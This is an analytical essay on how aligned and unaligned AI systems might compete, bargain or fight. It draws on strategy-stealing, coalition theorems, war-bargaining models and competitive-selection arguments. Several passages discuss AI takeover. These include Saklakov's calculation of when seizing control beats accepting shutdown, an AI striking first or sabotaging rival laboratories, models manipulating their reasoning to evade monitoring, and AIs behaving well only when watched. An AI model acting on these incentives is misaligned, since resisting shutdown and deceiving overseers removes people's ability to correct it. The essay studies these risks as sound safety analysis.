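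Karnofsky offers this as a plausible story, not a forecast. He puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in his careless future above 10 percent. He says the story depends on whether AI systems that do AI research mainly multiply at roughly human ability or mainly become far more capable than any human. Numbers would still matter in the first case, but in the second, a few advanced systems might beat a much larger population of older ones. Karnofsky finds the second case more dangerous and more likely, though he says it is hard to tell.

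OpenAI now plans for defense of this kind. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the world will need powerful aligned AI to secure its infrastructure, defend against rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. He considers this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. But he also believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

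OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write down as they work. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any. The defenders OpenAI hopes to build are therefore becoming harder to check as they become more useful. A developer that rushes to produce a defender could end up with another unaligned system.

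### Matching the minority

Even if the nine never defeat the tenth system, they might keep it from gaining ground by being as good as it is at acquiring influence. In *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved a theorem that supports this idea. In a *unit-sum game*, the players divide a fixed total of 1, so one player can gain only what others lose. The game is *symmetric* if any two players who swapped actions would also swap shares. The players may act at random, and they may not know some fact that affects the result, such as which raw material will turn out to be valuable.

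Suppose people hold 99 percent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1 percent. The people form 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. Each group independently follows the same policy as the AI, including any random choices in it. All 100 parties now behave alike in a game that treats them alike, so they have the same expected share, *x*. The shares add up to 1, which gives

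100*x* = 1, so *x* = 1/100.

The AI can expect 1 percent, and the 99 groups together can expect 99 percent. More generally, a coalition that can form *k* groups of its rival's size can secure an expected share of at least

*k* / (*k* + 1).

In the ten-developer case *k* is 9, and the nine can secure 90 percent.

Only whole groups count toward *k*. A coalition with 60 percent of the resources can form just one group as large as its 40 percent rival, so the theorem guarantees it a half. A commenter showed that no better guarantee holds for every such game.

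Minorities have no such guarantee. Taylor proves this with a game in which each player picks one of a great many options and those who pick the most popular option share the whole prize. If 51 of 100 players secretly agree on an option at random, the other 49 will almost always miss it and get nothing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's aligned tenth of the population, which was supposed to give humanity some advocates, therefore can't count on matching to preserve even its one-tenth share.

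Under the theorem for majorities, the 99 groups can act independently of one another, and each has to be only as well organized internally as the AI. They don't need a common secret, which would be risky to depend on because a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

Other groups need to know the AI's policy and adapt it to their own circumstances, which Taylor considers a major difficulty. An AI might get rich by building a power station on a river that it controls. Another group can't build on the same river, so it has to work out an equivalent plan for the land it has. Nobody has a general method for translating one agent's plan into another's.

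### From the theorem to the world

This result would carry over to the real world under what Christiano in 2019 called the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly large group of people could use a corresponding one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence they can decide how to use later, which matters because people, unlike an AI that wants paperclips, have not yet worked out what kind of future they want.

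The name comes from an argument about two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, without watching and imitating the opponent. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Readers often object that an aligned AI would copy an unaligned one's strategy too late. In a gunfight, a cowboy who learns from his opponent that the best strategy is to shoot first has already been shot. Christiano answers that an aligned AI would use an equally good method of searching for strategies, so it could find the same plan at the same time instead of observing the unaligned AI and imitating it. But if the best plan is to kill everyone else without warning, people who want everyone else to live can't adopt it even if they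 find it, and they may not know that they have an enemy.

Christiano finds the assumption most convincing for plans that gather resources, because an aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned AI would, but for a different owner. He also treats the long-run future as a nearly fixed total. What people can eventually achieve depends mostly on the distant stars, which nobody can affect yet, and settling space a few decades sooner or later makes little difference over billions of years. Unless somebody causes extinction, today's choices mostly decide how much weight each party's preferences get.

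### Where matching fails

Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, the most important being unsolved alignment. If every very capable AI wanted paperclips, building one would help only someone who wanted paperclips. The starting numbers also depend on alignment, because people who deploy systems they can't align will not hold 99 percent of the world's resources for long. The argument applies to a world that has mostly solved alignment but still produces an occasional unaligned system, as in the ten-developer case.

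People also need food, air and a habitable climate, and an AI may not. It could threaten to release a plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. But machines rely on power stations, chip factories and other complicated infrastructure, so it isn't obvious which side would be more fragile.

An aligned AI has a further weakness if it takes its goals from a living person. An opponent can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind, without having to kill them. People could protect themselves by refusing to talk to anyone outside a controlled setting, but Christiano expects many to find that harder to bear than physical isolation. It may also be easier to win people over to a simple ideology than to complicated values, which would make persuasion less effective for those who hold the complicated values.

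Threats to destroy everything also break the symmetry. Suppose 99 percent of agents want one kind of world, 1 percent want another, and the minority threatens to wreck both unless it gets half. The majority can't make the same threat, since it has nearly everything to lose. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover such cases because it assumes a fixed total, but war can reduce the total.

A small game shows how much difference this can make, even between two equally strong players. A careful player values winning at 3, its rival's victory at 2 and the destruction of everything at 0. Its reckless rival values winning at 3 and any other result at 0. Each in turn may press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of destroying everything. If neither presses it, a coin toss decides the winner. The careful player moves first and may also surrender.

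When its turn comes, the reckless player will press the button, because a 60 percent chance of winning is better than 50 percent. The careful player can foresee this. If it waits, it can expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If it presses the button itself, it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If it surrenders, it gets 2 for certain, so it surrenders, and the reckless player wins everything without pressing the button.

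The result depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. If the careful player valued a world run by its rival at 0, it would press the button first, and both sides would face a 40 percent chance of destruction. So an unaligned AI that left people reasonably well off could win more concessions through threats than one that planned to kill them, because people would gain something by giving in.

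Christiano has no firm opinion on how serious threats would be. He worries less about recklessness that stops short of a threat, such as a project that accepts a high risk of accidental extinction in return for speed. He thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Fewer people are trying to cause it, but he does not think the number is small enough to make accidents the larger danger. He notes that this depends on present technology and could change.

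Unaligned systems might also cooperate better than people do. If their goals are easy to write down precisely, several of them could agree on an exact compromise and pursue it as a single agent. Suppose ten of them, each with 1 percent of the resources, combine. By Taylor's theorem, people with the other 90 percent can still secure 90 percent, but now they need nine groups that are each as united as the combined AI. Christiano doesn't expect this to be a large problem, because he thinks people who all want flexible influence have adequate ways to cooperate.

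The most easily measured failure comes from the fact that people want things now. They spend money on holidays, medicine and their children, while an AI that cares only about the distant future can invest everything. Let *a* be the AI's share of resources and *s* the fraction of their own resources that people devote to the future. The AI's eventual share of influence is then

*a* / [*a* + *s*(1 − *a*)].

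If the AI starts with 1 percent and people save a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI invests 1 unit and people invest 9.9. The AI's share rises about ninefold, to 1/10.9 or about 9 percent, but people still keep 91 percent.

The same habits would hurt the majority far more in the ten-developer case. Suppose the tenth system controls 10 percent of the resources and invests all of it, while the people behind the other nine save a tenth of their 90 percent. The tenth system then invests 10 units and they invest 9, so it ends up with about 53 percent, and the other nine lose their majority without anyone attacking them.

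Christiano expects the real effect to be smaller, because people can pursue many of their short-term goals while defending themselves and acquiring resources. He also regards it as a one-time loss, although those who expect competition to gradually reduce human influence would dispute that. A majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savings.

### Whether an obedient AI can keep up

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, thinks the assumption conflicts with the kind of AI Christiano wants to build. Christiano wants systems to be *corrigible*, which means that they accept correction and help people stay in control. But people make many mistakes compared with an ideal strategist, and an AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than an unaligned rival that exploits them and plans far ahead with superhuman skill. For example, people often fail to understand complicated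 strategies, and an AI that uses only strategies its owner understands can't match a rival that is free to use any strategy it finds.

Christiano replied that he had a broader kind of obedience in mind. The owner's instruction would be closer to "acquire influence that I can use later, and keep me in control of it" than to "start a car company to make money." An owner who believes that rival systems are collecting more useful resources would want the AI to collect those instead, and the AI could do so even if the owner could not have identified them.

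Dai pointed out that Christiano had earlier described corrigible systems with much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anybody. Christiano explained that those systems were a stage in training, and that the AI people eventually used would learn from a smarter one. Dai was not satisfied and compared the owner to a person playing chess against a superhuman machine. The player may know that the machine is gaining better positions, but knowing this doesn't help unless the player hands every move to another machine whose only aim is to win. Christiano had already said he would not have time to continue, so the disagreement was left unresolved.

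Christiano's reply shows that an AI can obey its owner and still use plans that the owner doesn't follow. But such plans make the owner's position less secure, because an aligned system that gains influence for reasons its owner doesn't understand looks much like an unaligned system doing the same. Dai also asked whether such an AI would resist being switched off if it judged that its owner, on reflection, would want it to keep running. Christiano allowed that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case, to be safe. If they do, the nine may give up some ability to compete so that they can notice when one of their own systems has gone wrong.

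Christiano ends his discussion by remarking that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something harmful rather than rely on copying. It can tax an AI that saves everything, refuse to sell computers to one that makes threats, or shut down the building where it runs. This would deal with several of the failures on his list, including some that even skillful imitation could not fix. But it requires more cooperation than Taylor's theorem does. The 99 groups in the theorem can act independently, whereas groups that want to stop the AI have to agree on which system is dangerous and who will take the risk of acting against it.

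## The view that aligned and unaligned systems can coexist by bargaining and deterrence

Writers who hope to prevent unaligned systems, or to contain a minority of them, expect to keep those systems powerless. A third group considers what happens if nobody can defeat an unaligned system without unacceptable losses. Hostile states often coexist for decades, and AI systems with different goals might do the same.

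Instrumental convergence gives systems with different goals a reason to fight and a reason not to. Suppose Bostrom's pi calculator and his sand counter share a planet. Neither cares about the other's goal, but both can use the same computers and electricity. Each could take these from the other, so each threatens the other as well as people. But a war would destroy computers and power stations, and the loser would probably never be able to pursue its goal again. Because both machines can use the same resources, they could divide them instead of fighting.

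### Whether unlike goals make rivals

In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) doubts that instrumental convergence is strong enough to make catastrophe the default result of building a superintelligence. He separates two claims that people often conflate: that it is useful for an agent to *have* resources, and that it is rational for the agent to *pursue* them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, a rival's computers may be very valuable to an AI system, but attacking to get them may still be a bad idea.

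To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia wants it, favoring none in advance. Given any two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. But in larger or longer decisions, Sia leans toward acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or allow more choices later.

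Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources or better technology. He shows that the option that leaves more choices for later can be the one that risks survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. If Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to choose roulette, because more of the possible plans begin that way.

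Gallow finds preserving one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject even that one in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

These results depend on desires being random, but developers shape them by training systems to finish long projects, and more computers help with most long projects. Gallow grants that we need empirical work on what future systems will want. His argument is effective against the claim that any two superintelligences must be enemies, but it is much less informative about ten systems that companies have trained to do similar work that requires a lot of resources.

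### Why a settlement can beat a war

Even systems that want the same resources need not fight over them. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard theory. War harms both sides, so both would be better off reaching the same result without it, and Fearon asks what stops them from doing so.

Let two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share lies between

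*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose an unaligned AI would defeat people and their aligned systems with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 0.1 of the value at stake by fighting. The AI can expect 0.6 from war and people can expect 0.2. Any split of that value that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting.

Peace on these terms leaves people with only 20 to 40 percent. Each side's share still depends on how it would do in a war, so aligned systems can help by reducing the unaligned AI's chance of winning. If they reduced it to 20 percent, the AI's share would be between 10 and 30 percent, and people would keep at least 70 percent without a war.

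Fearon's argument assumes that both sides recognize there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the prize can be divided. The last assumption is plausible for computers, energy and land, which are easy to divide. The assumption about risk is more doubtful for AI, since a system might value total victory far more than twice as much as half the prize. It would then gamble where a more cautious system would settle.

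Goldstein applies this theory to AI and people, but only to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He excludes much stronger systems, comparing them to people who step on anthills and don't negotiate with the ants. A commenter on his online summary had always pictured an AI catastrophe as more like a hurricane, with which nobody can negotiate. Under Fearon's formula, if the AI is certain to win, people can keep at most *c*<sub>A</sub>, the amount the AI would lose by fighting, so they have no bargaining power if it would lose nothing.

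### Why the settlement may fail

The two sides can fail to reach a settlement if they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose each side would lose 0.1 of the prize by fighting, and the AI correctly puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while people put it at 0.4. The AI expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, so it demands at least 0.6. People think their own chance is 0.6, so they expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and demand at least 0.5. The demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both sides.

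The sides can't always correct such a mistake by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and sometimes a reason to hide it. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians by explaining its plan, because the plan was less likely to work if they knew it. An AI that relied on a secret flaw in its opponents' software would have the same problem. It could prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which its opponents would then repair.

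Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually common between AI and people. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. The two sides have never fought, and they may reason very differently from the same evidence. He also thinks many people will regard AI systems as mere tools and so put humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent. Aligned systems could reduce this problem by estimating an unaligned system's abilities more accurately than people can, if people believed them.

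A second obstacle is the advantage of striking first. Suppose the AI wins with probability 0.85 if it attacks first and 0.55 if people do, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. The AI then needs a share of at least 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 to refrain from attacking, and people need at least 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. These shares add up to 1.1, so no split satisfies both, although both sides would prefer many splits to the war they get. In general, no peace agreement is self-enforcing if striking first changes the probability of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

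Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought the first blow was extremely valuable, they did not conclude that they had to attack regardless of how the dispute was settled. They had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. AI systems might have less of this reassuring experience, especially if new methods of attack appeared every few months.

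The most serious obstacle to a deal with an AI is that the balance of power may change afterward. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.7 to 0.95 as it improves, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the AI cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain. If people fight now, they can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If they wait, the AI will accept nothing less than 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which leaves them at most 0.15. They therefore do better to fight now, even though a permanent split of 70 to 30 would have been better for both sides than war.

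In Fearon's own model, the rising side leaves the other only what it could get by fighting. In this example, war after the shift is worth less than nothing to people, so the AI could demand everything. But the AI could let people have the whole prize until the shift. If that period accounted for at least a fifth of the prize's total value, waiting would be no worse for them than fighting, even if they got nothing afterward. If they could count on 0.15 of the prize afterward, the period would need to account for only about 6 percent of the total value. A slow shift therefore makes peace easier to keep than a sudden one.

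In this model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. The AI can foresee this and may strike first, even if it would prefer to keep the bargain.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such shifts. Developers keep adding computing power and data, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems may improve themselves. The obvious safeguards are hard to negotiate because any agreement on them affects bargaining power in every later dispute. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI's position, while winning the right to improve itself would strengthen it.

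Whether a bargain lasts depends on the two sides' relative power. If the nine aligned systems in the ten-developer case improve as fast as the tenth, its chance of winning needn't rise, and an old bargain can remain acceptable. Goldstein would also limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which is roughly what the pacing proposals of 2026 would do. Fearon describes another remedy from European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains to give them less reason to attack. An AI might similarly hand over some of its computers as its software improved, though people would need a way to check how much the software had improved.

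If war breaks out, the sides can still limit it. Goldstein represents the choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side does best by making the same choice as the other, so its decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

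The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents settle on limits that both can easily recognize, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that AI and people would lack such limits. An AI may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in exchange for the safety of their own, and its data centers may be in the middle of human cities. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a cluster of computers.

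Fearon finds it farfetched that a few states would fail to agree if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk to each other. His argument applies at least as well to AI systems that can negotiate in any human language. The lack of familiar focal points seems less dangerous than the lack of any way to enforce an agreement.

### When a takeover attempt would pay

A model from January 2026 puts numbers on one AI's decision to rebel. In it, Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns one unit of reward at every step until people switch it off. They do so with probability *p* at each step. The AI discounts the future by a factor γ, so a unit of reward one step away is worth γ today. It can also seize control, which costs it *C* once and removes the risk of shutdown forever. Seizing control pays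 if *C* is less than

γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / [1 − γ(1 − *p*)].

For an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, future reward under its own control is worth 99, and staying under human control is worth about 50.25. The AI therefore does better by fighting if the loss from fighting is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. A less patient AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would fight only if the loss was below about 3.74, even if its risk of shutdown was 10 percent per step.

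Saklakov concludes that no peace is stable if the AI loses nothing by rebelling, because people who understand its incentives will shut it down first, and it will expect them to. He represents an aligned AI as one that would lose so much by rebelling that it never does.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. It has one AI and one human authority, and neither can offer the other a deal. Saklakov only conjectures that, in a world with several AI systems, a single one with a motive to seize power could destabilize the peace for everyone.

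This result depends heavily on the first assumption. Suppose instead that a takeover succeeds with probability *q*, and that failure means immediate shutdown. The attempt is now worth 99*q* minus its cost. Even if that cost were zero, the AI would gain by trying only if *q* were above about 0.51. Aligned systems could therefore deter this AI by reducing the chance of a successful takeover below one half, without changing its goals or promising it anything.

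People could also make obedience more attractive. If they reduced the risk of shutdown to 0.1 percent per step, staying under control would be worth about 91 to an AI. An AI that was certain to win would then rebel only if its losses from rebelling were below about 8, and one that might fail would need a 92 percent chance of success. But people would then rarely switch off a system, even when they had good reason to distrust it.

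Competition from other unaligned systems could push an AI to attack before it is ready. After defeating humanity, it would still have to deal with every other AI that wanted a different future. Suppose it now has no rivals and a 2 percent chance of defeating humanity. That chance grows by half each year, while the number of equally strong contenders, itself included, doubles. If it attacks now, its chance of final victory is 2 percent. In a year, it will have a 3 percent chance of defeating humanity and an even chance of beating the one other contender, so its chance of final victory will be 1.5 percent. That chance keeps falling the longer it waits, so it attacks now, despite a 98 percent chance of failure.

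A system that improves faster than its rivals would do better to wait before attacking. The systems with the strongest reason to attack early are those that improve slowly and expect stronger rivals soon. A developer's next model can be such a rival if its goals differ even slightly, because it will replace the old one. So people might see many clumsy, failed attacks and strengthen their defenses before a really dangerous system attacked.

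This reasoning treats victory as all or nothing, however. An AI that wants paperclips and another that wants pencils could agree to split the available matter equally. If each values its product in proportion to the amount, both would prefer this split to a destructive fight with even odds. They might then wait and attack people together, although each would risk the other striking first. An AI could also delay its rivals by quietly sabotaging the laboratories building them. A long period without attacks would therefore be poor evidence that all existing systems were aligned.

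### One winner or many survivors

Whether people should hope for many systems or one depends partly on how well a minority of aligned systems can bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many systems, even in their thought experiment where each new superintelligence has only a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

On average, aligned systems hold a tenth of the power whether one system wins or many survive. With a single winner, people have a one-in-ten chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing, while with many survivors they get a fairly reliable tenth. Anyone who mainly wants humanity to survive should prefer the reliable tenth, since people need only a tiny part of the universe's resources to live on. Someone who thinks a future is twice as good if people control twice as much of it has no such reason to prefer the reliable tenth.

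A large population of AI systems is likely to include at least one friendly system only if each system's chance of being friendly is independent of the others'. If that chance is 10 percent, a group of ten has a 65 percent chance of including a friendly system, and a group of 44 has a 99 percent chance. But systems trained by the same method may well have the same flaws, in which case their chances are not independent.

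Aligned systems with a tenth of the power must also be able to keep their share. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Suppose two hostile groups of unaligned systems each hold 45 percent of the power and the aligned systems hold the remaining 10. Either group could win a majority by gaining the aligned systems' support, so both have a reason to offer people something. If the unaligned systems unite, people lose this advantage. With a 10 percent chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, the aligned minority's expected payoff from a war is zero, and Fearon's range for its share runs from 0 to 0.2. The unaligned systems could offer it almost nothing and still expect it to accept.

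Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that gambling on one dominant system might be safer if long wars between AI systems were likely enough. Many systems will also survive only if the first one can't destroy the others before they have defenses.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

States might deter a rival from using AI to gain control over all the others by threatening to sabotage its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centers. To keep a crisis from getting out of hand, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that they build large data centers away from cities.

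In the bargaining model, sabotage is meant to prevent the rise from 0.7 to 0.95. Goldstein mentions a precedent in Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was intended to prevent such a shift. But a reactor is easy to recognize, while a data center training a decisive system may look much like one serving customers, and satellites can't detect a better algorithm. If capabilities rise abruptly, rivals may not know when to act until it is too late.

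The threat also applies to whichever developer has a large lead, whether or not its system is aligned. It could prevent an unaligned system from becoming dominant, but it could equally prevent an aligned leader from restraining the others. The threat works on an unaligned AI only while the AI depends on data centers that its opponents can find. Once it has copied itself elsewhere, bombing those data centers may accomplish little.

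### Reassurance by the leader

A leader might instead try to remove its rivals' motive for sabotage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They are unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but governments that feared a rival would gain one might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Patell and Guest note that analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is.

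The paper gives two reasons to doubt a leader's promises. The *power shift problem* is that a loss large enough to restrain a country today may be trivial once AI has made that country much richer and stronger. A government with aggressive plans could also behave well until it no longer had to. The *type shift problem* is that the country's intentions may change. A sincere president will leave office, and even the same officials may want different things when they have the power to get them.

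One possible answer is to *tie one's hands*, which means arranging to be penalized for breaking a promise. In the worked example, suppose the AI has agreed to take 0.7, and its chance of winning a war then rises to 0.95. It can now expect 0.85 from war, so breaking the agreement gains it 0.15. A penalty worth more than 0.15 of everything in dispute would deter it, provided it couldn't use its new power to escape the penalty. Public disapproval, the usual penalty for a government that breaks its word, seems far too small, and American voters might not even object to a broken promise that benefited them.

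Patell and Guest therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, which would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to carry out the threat. They think restraint is hard to prove if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, but easier under more realistic conditions. Other governments may doubt that such power is possible or expect to catch up later, so a partial reassurance could be enough to keep them from attacking.

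Patell and Guest write about governments, but people would have similar doubts about an unaligned AI that offered peace. Its good behavior while weak would be little evidence of how it would act when strong. People would have trouble reassuring the AI too, since a later government could cancel any promise not to switch it off.

### Deals between AI systems

AI systems might solve this problem by means that human governments don't have. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings, and in both the leading American and Chinese systems make a deal. They jointly design a new AI called Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty, and the two countries replace their chips with hardware that reveals tampering and runs only Consensus-1, so neither side has to trust the other to keep its word.

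In the first ending, both systems are unaligned. Their goals differ, but they easily compromise and design a new AI that serves them both. People believe it will serve humanity, but after some time it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The bargain between the two systems works as Fearon's theory would suggest, although people are not a party to it.

In the second ending, the American system is aligned and the Chinese one is not. The Chinese system secretly offers to betray its government in return for a share of future resources. The American system reports the offer to the people who oversee it, and they accept because the alternatives look worse. The unaligned system receives rights to a few distant galaxies, and people keep Earth and everything else.

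Because these are stories, we can't use them to judge how likely either deal is, but they show why peace between AI systems is different from safety for people. The second deal protects people because one of the negotiators works for them, tells them what the other has offered, and is strong enough that the other can't simply refuse. A much weaker aligned system could be just as honest and still be offered only bad terms.

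## The view that competition wears alignment away

Even if AI systems kept a lasting peace, how much each of them controls could change. Suppose the nine aligned systems in the ten-developer case contain the tenth, or reach a bargain with it that everyone keeps. All ten would still compete for customers, computers and energy, and the tenth could grow faster by reinvesting more of what it earns. Over decades, it could come to control more than the other nine, even if they won every open fight.

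Assadi (2025), in *Will humanity choose its future?*, calls such an outcome an *evolutionary future*, a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The paper's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although nobody decided that humanity should farm.

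Bostrom (2004) raised this worry before today's AI existed, warning in *The Future of Human Evolution* that evolution might keep producing complex, intelligent forms of organization and still lead to a dystopia. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom's later work, digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete.

### Human labor and human values

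In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values, such as pleasure, beauty, concern for the weak and the prevention of suffering, can survive this kind of competition. His argument is about good values rather than obedience, but it also covers AI systems that obey people who hold such values.

Carlsmith thinks it nearly certain that human labor can't compete in the long run, because machines will eventually do almost all work more efficiently. But people can supply the values that direct work without doing the work themselves, as parents do when they hire a security guard. In the same way, very competitive AI systems might earn money and defend it for people who no longer work. Keeping human values in charge therefore might not require the massive limits on competition that would be needed to keep people at work forever.

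Preserving alignment might still require some limits on competition, because values can put a system at a disadvantage. Even if developers could point an AI at any goal without giving anything up, so that the technical part of the alignment tax was zero, a system that refuses to lie or steal would have fewer options than one that doesn't. A system that stops to reflect on what is good also moves more slowly.

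The rival that worries Carlsmith most is one with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. The strategy-stealing assumption looks plausible against an AI that wants paperclips, because that AI also needs resources left over at the end. But suppose burning a whole galaxy would make a fleet of spacecraft 1 percent faster on its way to the next one. Neither people nor the paperclip AI would want to do that, and they could agree not to. The locust-like AI would do it, and no agreement would persuade it to stop, because it wants nothing except to grow and consume.

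Carlsmith therefore separates races that leave everyone worse off, which better coordination could end, from conflicts in which one side prefers the race. He admits that the locust is a slightly unfair example, since he could pick it from among all possible rivals. When a listener pointed out that real systems would be half-locusts at most, he answered that competition still pushes systems in that direction. A system that values growth for its own sake slightly more than its rivals do may have a small advantage, which would compound over time.

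### How a growth gap compounds

Suppose aligned systems start with 99 percent of all resources and grow by 80 percent a year, while unaligned systems start with 1 percent and double every year. The two sides are equal after *t* years if

99 × 1.8^*t* = 2^*t*, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(2/1.8) ≈ 44,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The aligned share is still about 92 percent after 20 years. It falls to 59 percent after 40 years and 15 percent after 60, so the early decades give little warning of how quickly the majority will disappear.

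The growth rates are only illustrative, and the date depends heavily on the gap between them. Here the unaligned systems always double each year:

| Yearly growth of aligned systems | Years until equal, starting at 99 to 1 | Years until equal, starting at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 917 | 438 |
| 95% | 181 | 87 |
| 90% | 90 | 43 |
| 80% | 44 | 21 |
| 50% | 16 | 8 |

Halving the gap roughly doubles the time unaligned systems take to reach half of everything, but making them rarer at the start helps much less. If they began with 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, a gap of 20 points would still give them half after about 66 years. The nine aligned systems in the ten-developer case start with a smaller majority and would lose it in 21 years.

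However, doubling every year for 44 years multiplies a system's resources more than ten trillion times, which is impossible on Earth. If total resources could grow only a thousandfold, growth would end in the twelfth year, with the unaligned systems holding about 3 percent. After that, they could gain more only by taking resources from slower growers, as the farmers did, or by finding new ones in space. A growth gap is therefore most dangerous if expansion can continue for a very long time or if the faster side can displace the slower one.

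### Where faster growers would come from

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition would produce unaligned AI systems even if nobody wanted them. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it tends to earn more, and rivals imitate it. An AI that is hard to switch off is also more likely to last long enough for someone to copy it. After many generations, the most common systems may be deceptive and power-seeking. In the limit, which Hendrycks calls "fitness convergence", systems that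 value only their own spread outcompete those that value anything else.

Even without an unaligned system at the start, nine aligned developers could produce one by relaxing their rules a little with each version. But selection favors whatever spreads, and Hendrycks agrees that being useful also helps an AI spread. Customers and courts can make a harmful trait a disadvantage if they can recognize it. Hendrycks responds that punishment removes only the behavior people can see. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that made its engines run more cleanly during US government emissions tests. An AI that behaves well only when observed would survive the same kind of selection.

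AI systems also differ from animals in a way that helps the nine. Assadi notes that software can correct copying errors and that people may be able to restore an AI to an earlier state if its goals have drifted. Developers could therefore undo accidental drift if they noticed it. But this wouldn't stop a developer from deliberately weakening the rules to keep up with a competitor.

### Losing control to obedient systems

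Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose influence even if no AI disobeys. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Firms need workers, whose wages have long made up about 60 percent of the US economy, and those wages let people pay for what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives rulers a reason to educate the public and listen to it. If AI does this work better, companies and countries that keep people involved fall behind those that don't. People then have less money to spend and less to withhold from a government that ignores them. AI companies can use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which speeds up the replacement.

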